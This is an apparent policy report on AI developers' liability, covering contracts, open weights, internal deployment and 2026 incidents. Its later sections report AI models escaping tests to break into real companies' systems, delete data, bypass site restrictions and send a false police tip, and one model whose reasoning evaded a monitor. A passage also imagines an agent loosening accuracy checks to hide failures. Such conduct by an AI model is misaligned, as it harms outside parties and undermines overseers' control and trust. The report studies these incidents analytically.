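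Suppose speeding between passengers and cutting across traffic to reach them earns a driver an extra $3,000 a year but adds $5,000 to the expected cost of repairs and insurance. An owner-driver would lose $2,000 by driving this way, but a lessee would gain nearly $3,000 because the taxi's owner pays almost all of the added cost. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost. The owner cannot easily prevent it with a contract, because he is usually not there to see how the lessee drives.

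Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, compared all the city's long-term taxi lessees with its owner-drivers. The lessees had more accidents and driving violations. He concludes that moral hazard explains "a sizable fraction" of the lessees' accidents, driving violations and failed vehicle inspections.

Simply comparing owners with leasing drivers could not have shown this, because a patient, careful person may be more likely to save for a taxi license, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and would drive carefully in anyone's car. The same selection problem makes Waymo's record hard to interpret. Schneider addressed the problem by following drivers who switched from leasing to owning, which compares each person with himself. He also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether someone owns a taxi but should have no other connection with how well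 he drives. If driving varies with this factor, the difference is more likely to come from ownership itself.

Both methods have weaknesses. A driver might buy a taxi around when he marries or decides to settle down, and either change could make him more careful. An instrument fails if it affects driving other than through ownership. But both methods would have to err in the same direction to produce a false result, so the study is much stronger evidence about incentives than any comparison of Waymo with Tesla.

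Jackson and Schneider then asked whether lessees drive better when they have a personal reason to protect the owner. Most of the city's taxi drivers were immigrants, from 146 countries, and many leased from an owner born in the same country. These lessees had better records than those whose owners came from elsewhere. The result held for drivers who changed owners. It also held when the researchers used the distance from a driver's home to the nearest owner from the same country as an instrumental variable, and when they compared whole countries of birth.

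In a later draft, Jackson and Schneider say they relied mainly on summonses for breaking taxi rules because only 4% of drivers had a serious accident in six months, while 24% received a summons. The improvement was greatest for violations that cost the owner money. It was also greater when the owner lived among many people from his own country, but did not depend on how many such people lived near the driver. This suggests that drivers feared for their standing in the owner's community. A driver who does not pay for damage may therefore still take care of other people's property if he has something else to lose. The risk of losing its permit or its customers' trust could similarly make a robotaxi company more careful.

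Despite the name, a New York owner-driver resembles Waymo rather than the owner of a Tesla, because he makes the driving decisions and bears their costs. The lessee resembles a company that sells driver assistance, because he decides how the car moves while someone else pays for the repairs and insurance. Tesla's customers are like the owner who leases out the taxi. They cannot see how thoroughly the company tested its latest software, just as he cannot see how fast the lessee is driving.

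The comparison has limits. Much of what a taxi owner saves by driving carefully is damage to his own car, and he pays for injuries to pedestrians mainly through his insurance premiums. So although the studies show that people take more care when they bear more of the cost, they don't measure how much care people take to protect strangers. Owners and lessees also both risk being hurt in a crash, so even a lessee has a strong reason to avoid one. A software company's managers don't face that danger, so money could matter more to them than it does to a taxi driver.

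### Nuclear plants

The law on nuclear accidents sets out in advance who will pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends its main features as a model for AI. The plant's operator is strictly liable, and liability is exclusive, meaning it falls on the operator alone. The law also caps total liability and requires the operator to carry insurance. American law achieves exclusivity indirectly, because the operator's insurance also covers anyone else a court holds liable.

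Suppose a faulty valve causes a nuclear plant to release radiation. The neighbors claim compensation from the plant's operator, and the company that made the valve pays them nothing. They don't have to work out which of a hundred suppliers was to blame, and insurers don't have to cover the same accident separately for each supplier. In the formula for what a developer expects to pay, the operator's share of the damages, s, is 1 and the valve maker's is 0. The valve maker's main financial reason to be careful is that the operator may stop buying its valves.

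This arrangement makes sense when the operator is an electric utility with its own engineers, who can inspect a valve or reject a reactor design. It would make little sense for cars, because a Tesla owner would be liable for every crash and Tesla, as the supplier, would pay victims nothing. The nuclear precedent therefore supports making one party clearly responsible, but does not show that this party should be the developer. Trout argues separately that AI developers should be liable because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply.

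The limit on liability appears to weaken the operator's incentive. If an accident did $100 billion of harm and the limit were $15 billion, the operator and its insurers would pay for 15% of it. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. An uninsured utility with $5 billion could pay no more than that, so a $15 billion limit with compulsory insurance would triple what the victims receive. Whether it would also make the plant safer depends on whether insurers charge more to cover a dangerous plant or are reluctant to cover it.

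In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant must first buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all US reactors contribute to a shared pool, up to a fixed amount per reactor. There are more than 90 reactors, so each accounts for only about 1% of the pool's payments, wherever the accident happens. The pool therefore gives an operator little additional reason to make its own plant safer, though it does give every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

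Nuclear insurers also inspect plants much more closely than car insurers inspect cars. American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of this liability insurance in the United States, sends specialized engineers to the plants and gives their recommendations to the operators. These inspections address Shavell's worry that an insurer may be unable to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its staff. Accidents are too rare for the insurer to set prices from past claims, so it has to study how one might happen. Trout argues that its monopoly helps, because an insurer with competitors may hesitate to pay for safety research that they can copy, or to impose strict rules that drive customers away. Nuclear operators must buy the insurance and cannot switch to another provider.

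Nuclear operators also inspect each other. An insurer that the utilities own requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which visits plants and spreads good practice. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Researchers who have studied the institute consider it very effective.

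But liability may explain little of the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself. The American system of nuclear liability dates from 1957, and the industry founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two decades of strict rules about who would pay had not been enough to make the utilities police each other. Trout himself attributes the success to peer pressure, the fragility of public trust and the constant threat of government action. That threat resembles the one to a robotaxi company's permit.

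Trout calls the nuclear system a success, but does not measure how many accidents it has prevented. That would be difficult because American plants have operated under the same liability law and federal safety regulator, so there are no similar plants without these rules to compare them with.

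## Who controls a frontier AI model after release?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that its developer sets through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer that wants to stay in control keeps the weights on servers it controls and gives customers access over the internet. The developer runs a hosted model and customers only use it, as with a robotaxi fleet, but the contracts customers sign are much more like Tesla's.

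### Five arrangements

The simplest way to use a hosted model is through the developer's app, such as ChatGPT. A business can also connect its software to the model through an application programming interface (API) or buy similar access from a cloud company such as Google. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download. Developers also use their models inside the company, which is called internal deployment.

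| Arrangement | Who chooses the uses | Who can watch | Who can update | Who can stop it | Who can refuse users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The user, within the developer's rules | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| API | The business customer and its users | Developer and customer | Developer | Developer | Both |
| Cloud resale | The business customer and its users | Cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows | Developer and cloud company together | Either company | Either company |
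| Open weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Nobody, for all copies | Nobody, for all copies |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A developer has most of the powers of a fleet operator over its own app. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend anyone whose use could harm OpenAI, its users or anyone else. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company change or withdraw its service without notice.

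When another company offers a model to its users through an API, the developer may know little about those users. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement lets OpenAI ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and lets OpenAI suspend the user directly if the customer is slow to act. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the model.

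When a developer sells its model through a cloud service, a third company owns the servers. In 2024, customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service Vertex still had a contract directly with Anthropic. The developer's agreement with the cloud company determines how much the developer can see and how quickly it can replace a faulty version. This is a little like Waymo's partnership with Uber in Austin, but the developers' standard terms contain no promise like Waymo's to accept liability.

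A developer can shut off a model it hosts. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality in real time. No developer could do that with weights that people had already downloaded.

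### What customers agree to

Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month to use Claude through the API and lets it manage company records. Claude misinterprets an instruction and deletes them, which costs the company $5 million. Anthropic's business terms limit Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, in this case $24,000, or about 0.5% of the loss. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, so the company might recover even less.

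OpenAI's terms are similar:

| Contract | Most the developer owes the customer | Who is responsible for what the model does | Outside claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user, for all the model's actions | Any that arise from the user's use |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | The user, who relies on its output at "sole risk" | Any that arise from use, but only if the user is a business |
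| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | The customer, who must judge whether output is suitable | Those about the customer's data or use that breaks certain rules |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' payments | The customer, for all use of the output | Those about the customer's applications, its content or use that breaks the agreement |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and some states and countries don't fully enforce them. An earlier version of OpenAI's business agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a summary of the newer version, still lists a cap of 12 months' spending. Large customers can presumably negotiate better terms.

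The terms matter more now that companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including any purchases, and require users to supervise the agents as closely as the task demands. Tesla's Model S manual gives owners much the same responsibilities.

A developer can therefore keep nearly all the control over a hosted model and leave most of the contractual risk with its customers. In the example of the deleted records, Anthropic could monitor, correct and switch off the model, yet it would bear less than 1% of the loss unless the accident also drove customers away.

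### People who signed nothing

A contract that caps a developer's liability does not bind people who never agreed to it. Suppose a start-up uses a developer's hosted model to build a product that tidies companies' shared files. The model deletes files belonging to a customer's supplier, which loses $3 million. The supplier never agreed to a cap, so it can sue both the start-up and the developer. If a court assigns 60% of the blame to the developer, the developer owes $1.8 million.

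But the developer may get that money back. OpenAI's business agreement requires customers to reimburse it for third-party claims related to their own applications, a promise called an indemnity. The developer pays nothing if the start-up has enough money and a court enforces the indemnity, but it bears 60% of the harm if the start-up is nearly bankrupt. A developer with such a contract therefore bears the most harm when its customers are poorest, so it has a reason to prefer rich customers or to insist that small ones buy insurance.

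Anthropic's business terms require less of the customer, who covers only claims about the data it provides and about uses that break certain rules. Anthropic could therefore have to pay for an accident at a company that followed those rules. Anthropic's lawyers might reply that nearly every claim relates to data the customer provided.

Both developers do accept one large risk. They will generally defend a business customer who is sued because the model's output infringes a copyright, and pay the damages without any cap. This puts the cost on the company that can more easily prevent the problem, since the developer chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. OpenAI withdraws the protection from customers who switched off or ignored relevant safety features, which gives customers a reason to leave them on. Developers could offer a similar promise for other kinds of harm. They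 may not do so because the losses could be much larger, or because customers have not insisted on it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving other risks with customers, because they decide what to use the model for. Suppose 99 customers use a model to draft letters and one uses it to make payments automatically, which creates an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the developer covered all losses and charged everyone the same, each customer would pay $100 a year. The customer making automatic payments would then have little reason to check them, even though it could have a person approve the large ones.

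Only the developer can repair a fault in the model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their models according to where the harm came from. Under such a rule, the developer might pay if the model misread a correct invoice, and the business might pay if it gave the model the wrong bank details. The standard contracts don't divide liability this way, except for copyright and similar claims.

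### How a hosted model differs from a robotaxi

Hosting a model most resembles running a fleet of cars when a fault needs correcting. Every customer of a hosted model can be using the same version, so the developer can correct it for all of them at once, as Waymo can across its fleet.

But a developer may learn less from its customers than Waymo learns from its cars. Waymo can study every trip, whereas Anthropic's business terms do not allow it to train models on customers' content. OpenAI promised business customers not to use their content to improve its services without permission. Businesses want these limits because they send the models confidential material. Consumer apps are more like Waymo's cars, because Anthropic may train on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even then, it uses conversations flagged for safety review.

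The customer's choice of task makes hosting a model more like selling it. A Waymo passenger chooses a destination, but Waymo chooses the route and decides which destinations to serve. An AI developer's usage policy forbids some tasks, but customers can ask for almost anything else. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may hand work to other agents. If the agent cheats buyers, the user can say he never asked for fraud, and the developer can say the user chose the goal. Their dispute would resemble the one between Mercedes and a driver whose car crashes while it is handing control back to the driver.

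The user is also expected to supervise, which is harder than supervising one car because an office worker might have a dozen agents running. Kretschmer and colleagues criticize the European Union's plans to rely on human oversight of AI because a system can produce far too many results for people to check, rare failures may not appear in a sample, and people often react too slowly to prevent harm. Kolt has similar doubts about monitoring agents that work at superhuman speed. A contract that requires supervision nobody can really provide puts the user in a moral crumple zone.

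Harm from AI can also be much harder to trace than a car crash. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening its standards for accuracy, which would hide the evidence that the physics was wrong. Someone might rely on the result months later without knowing that an agent had changed the simulation. If victims traced one in twenty such harms to the developer, and courts then held it responsible for half of the damage in those cases, it would bear 2.5% of the total cost, even without a cap on liability. A developer that hosts its own model may have excellent records of what happened, but they help a victim only if she knows to ask for them.

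Some of the most serious harms would be deliberate. A criminal can use a capable model to break into a hospital's computers, whereas a passenger can't easily use a Waymo to attack someone. A court would probably put most of the blame on the criminal, who may be impossible to find and unable to pay. Wansley identified the same problem with collisions that other drivers start. The developer might be able to prevent the attack cheaply by refusing certain requests or suspending a suspicious account, but it would save little in damages by doing so.

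Finally, a model can hurt many people at once. A bad software release could affect every robotaxi in a fleet, but the cars would crash one at a time and the company could stop them after the first few. If 10,000 businesses used the same model to write security software, an attacker who found one weakness might exploit it against all of them in an afternoon. If each business lost $1 million, the damage would total $10 billion. Under a liability cap of 12 months' fees, the developer would owe those customers, in total, at most about what they had paid it in a year.

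A liability limit like that makes the developer easier to insure and less likely to go bankrupt. Nuclear law combines its limit with strict liability and compulsory insurance, but the AI contracts contain only the limit.

### Open weights

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) notes that once an open-weight model's files are widely distributed, its developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the files.

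A developer can still attach license conditions to a model it releases. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K2, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), required very large businesses to display the model's name in their products. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes K3's license as restrictive. A license can influence a large company that Moonshot could sue, but a criminal would ignore it.

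Companies can still control some uses of an open-weight model. Many people will use K3 through a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor its users, change the model and cut off access. But anyone it refuses can find another host, or run their own copy if they have the computers to do so.

Safety work before release is more valuable when the developer cannot recall the model. Suppose a model has a fault that does $1 million of harm a week. A developer that hosts the model and corrects the fault after two weeks limits the harm to $2 million. With open weights, the harm could reach $52 million in the first year. A $5 million test that found the fault before release would be worth the money for the open model but not for the hosted one.

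Society would count the full $52 million that the test would save, but the developer of an open model would count only the share it expected to bear. That share may be small, because the developer may never learn who was using a copy that caused harm, and victims may not know which model it was. If the developer expected to bear 5%, the test would save it only $2.6 million, which is less than the test costs, so it would skip the test. Open weights therefore increase the need for early safety work but can weaken the developer's financial reason to do it.

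Moonshot did some of this work anyway, removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which had solved 33.3%.

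Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The cuts met that standard, because without them K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. The standard makes sense if attackers will download the strongest model available, but it allows every developer to release a model as capable as the least careful developer's.

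Moonshot does not seem to have lost much by making the cuts. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost level with the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that bears only a small part of the harm may still take a precaution if it gives up little by doing so, and Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Governments were worried about AI hacking, and K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after escaping from a test environment. China also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware, but only about a week before the release, which was probably too late to have affected the training. As with Cruise and Waymo, the fear of what a government might do may have mattered more than the prospect of paying damages.

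Some arguments for open weights do not depend on the developer's caution. Moonshot says open models help more organizations find and repair weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Other companies can also compete to host an open model, which helps when the developer runs short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Customers who run their own copy also can't lose access overnight, which happened to Anthropic's customers with Fable 5. Dean Ball of OpenAI has described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape", but OpenAI competes with those models.

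Outsiders can also study an open model closely, and they may be able to do so while it can still be changed. K3 was available as a hosted service for eleven days before its weights came out. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI used that time to produce the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The tests gave the public useful information, but nobody had the power to make Moonshot act on it.

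In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praises Moonshot's "frank account" of how it measured and reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Researchers can use the weights to test the model with reduced skills, but not the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks, because Moonshot did not release it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer often has a stronger model than the one it sells. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the most advanced models to be used this way first, especially to speed up AI research, and think some may never be released. If a model can do the work of scarce AI researchers, its developer may gain more by keeping it from competitors than by selling access.

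A developer that uses its own model internally has more complete control over it than Waymo has over its taxis. The developer chooses the task, the tools and which employees may use the model, and there is no customer to share the blame or sign an indemnity. If the model deletes the company's own files, the company bears the whole loss. If it harms outsiders, as when models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, no contract with the victims limits what the developer owes.

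But outsiders know the least about models that developers use only internally. A robotaxi on a public street has witnesses, and thousands of customers may notice when a hosted model starts behaving strangely. Only employees see an internal model, which may also have fewer safeguards than the version on sale. In the formula for what a developer expects to pay, s, its share of the damages, is close to 1, but d, the chance that a victim traces the harm to the developer, may be very low.

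Whether a safety law applies to a model that a company uses only internally can depend on how the law defines "deploy." Suppose a law requires a safety assessment before a company deploys a model. The company must do the assessment before using the model internally if "deploy" includes internal use, but if it means only offering the model to the public, the company can use it internally for a year without an assessment. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposed laws from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use.

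Wording that could cover internal use is open to dispute, and a company with a valuable internal model would have a strong reason to argue that internal use is not covered. A regulator could enforce the broader reading only if it knew the model existed. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that, before employees start using internal systems, developers tell selected government agencies what those systems can do and how they have tested them.

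## What have AI companies paid for harm done by models they run?

In 2026, while developers were testing their own AI models, the models broke into several outside organizations' computers. No customer had chosen the task or agreed to accept the blame, so these cases are the closest AI equivalent to a robotaxi crash with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, in which Claude tries to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude entered a real organization's systems.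 Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic considers the most serious damage. It took a company's login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. According to a later report, it also deleted records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude went on to enter more of that company's systems. In the last case, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

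Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Less serious cases emerged in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions, including a fee requirement. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's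 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular was running. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another organization.

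| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Claude, fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Claude, false police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Gemini, three break-ins | May | Late July | By September 18 | September 18 |

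None of the developers has announced paying anyone. Anthropic said in July that it was working with two of the organizations to "remediate" the incidents, which presumably took some staff time. It may also have compensated them privately.

### Victims who did not know

The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. The Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip either, and learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. None of them could have sued over incidents they did not know about. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the chance that a victim would trace the harm and make a claim (d in the formula for what a developer expects to pay) would have been close to zero.

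Anthropic did not know either, although it had the records. The runs in the four break-ins lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in, but nobody was watching them live. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three cases in about a day. As the operator, it could always have monitored its model, but it did so properly only after a competitor's embarrassment prompted it to.

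Anthropic then told the organizations within three days of identifying the cases, and the public three days after that. Google took longer to tell the public. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google says it contacted the affected companies but has not said when, so they may have known well before the public did.

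A developer that searches its records thoroughly creates evidence against itself. Cruise lost its permits partly because it had not told regulators what its car did. AI developers do not need a permit to test a model, so they risk less by staying silent. Anthropic disclosed these cases anyway, including some whose victims would probably never have found out. This suggests that something other than liability influenced it, such as its reputation for candor or the likelihood that Irregular would tell others.

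### Who was to blame?

A developer testing its own model may still be able to blame a contractor. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta attributing the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations.

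Suppose a court puts half the blame for a $5 million break-in on the contractor. The developer's share of the damages, s, is then only one half, even though the developer was testing its own model for its own purposes. If the contractor can't pay its $2.5 million, the victim may have to bear that part of the loss.

Anthropic was less inclined to blame its contractor. In July, it said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it also described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behavior. In September, after studying the first three cases in depth, it partly withdrew that description and concluded that Claude had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model had recognized that its target was a real company and still attacked it.

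The difference could matter in court, because whoever set up the test would seem responsible for an accidental internet connection, and whoever trained the model for its recklessness. By publishing the explanation that the model was reckless, Anthropic probably made a claim against itself easier to prove.

Sometimes another organization runs the tests on a developer's model. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic built the model, but the institute chose the test conditions, so a victim might have a claim against either.

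### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It later increased its monitoring, made its test environments more secure and set conditions that outside testers must meet before running an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved some teams to security work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October cases. Irregular also changed its procedures, with help from Google.

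Anthropic itself bore the costs of pausing training and reassigning staff. These costs probably exceeded any compensation it could have owed, although it has not published a figure. But much of the spending paid for future safety, so it is better understood as a precaution prompted by an incentive than as a penalty. Anthropic also made its first changes before any victim had complained and months before the public knew of any federal inquiry. As with Waymo's early restrictions on freeway driving, the threat of damages can hardly have been the main reason.

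The changes have not removed the underlying problem. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real system.

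Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the original break-ins. Its new live monitors detected such behavior reliably. Another monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning contained persistent arguments that its surroundings weren't real.

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, would have blocked all three of the main break-ins. Anthropic had turned such safeguards off for the tests to measure what the models could do without them. People outside the test environment were therefore exposed to a more dangerous version of Claude than paying customers were. Tests like this have a good purpose, but they make a secure test environment much more important, and the people outside had no say in how secure it was.

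### Federal and European inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began looking into the incidents in the summer. On October 15, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

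The FTC may have difficulty using consumer law here, because the organizations that Claude broke into were not consumers of Claude. It would have a stronger case if it could show that a company had misled its customers about safety. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order restricting the company's conduct, and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

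An inquiry can still be expensive. If doubts about safety lowered a developer's $500 billion valuation by 1%, its owners would lose $5 billion, a thousand times the harm from a $5 million break-in. Anthropic has acknowledged that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

The European Commission can impose larger penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

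But the Commission may not have the power to punish developers for these incidents. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers testing of this kind. If they are right, a developer could face a large fine for a fault in a model it sells but no fine for the same fault in a model it is still testing.

The inquiries may also lead developers that have not yet searched their own records to conclude that it is safer not to look. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two developers to disclose break-ins and the first two that the FTC was known to have subpoenaed, though it later demanded testimony from people at other AI companies too. Regulators could avoid this by treating a company that promptly reports an incident much more leniently than one whose incident they discover themselves.

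### Chatbots and self-harm

Hosted products have led to more lawsuits than internal tests have, because the victims' families can read the conversations. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personalities. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, and Google, which had hired the founders.

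Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the payments with the harm.

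OpenAI faces similar claims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI responded in court that he had broken its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Tesla likewise argued in *Benavides* that a user had ignored its instructions. This defense may be weaker for a developer that hosts its model, because OpenAI could see the conversations and end them. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025.

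Both companies made changes soon after the lawsuits. Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued. A year later, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued and introduced them by the end of September 2025.

Only the timing connects these changes to the lawsuits. OpenAI had probably started work on its parental controls before the family sued, since it could hardly have designed them in a week, though the lawsuit may have sped up the work. Character.AI made its largest change only after the FTC had opened a separate inquiry into companion chatbots and California had passed a law about them. The change also cost the company relatively little, since fewer than a tenth of its users said they were under 18. As with robotaxis, it is hard to separate fear of damages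 from fear of regulators and bad publicity.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of about 500,000 books. This is by far the largest known payment by an AI developer, but it was unrelated to anything Anthropic's models did. The authors could check whether their books were on a list, and they did not have to prove how much they had lost because copyright law sets minimum damages. The claim succeeded because the harm was easy to trace and price, which is true of few of the harms that AI models cause.

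### Can the developers pay?

Anthropic can easily afford to pay for ordinary accidents. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing of November 2, 2026. At that rate, it takes about eight days to bring in the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay for the books. It had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge that did not reduce the cash available to pay a claim.

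A very large claim would be different, because the victims might have to share the company's remaining assets with its suppliers. The filing also lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing. If a disaster bankrupted the company, suppliers could demand compensation for broken contracts. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $100 billion, owed its suppliers $400 billion and had caused $600 billion of harm. If everyone received the same fraction of what they were owed, the victims would get $60 billion, or 10% of their losses. Without the suppliers' claims, they would get all $100 billion.

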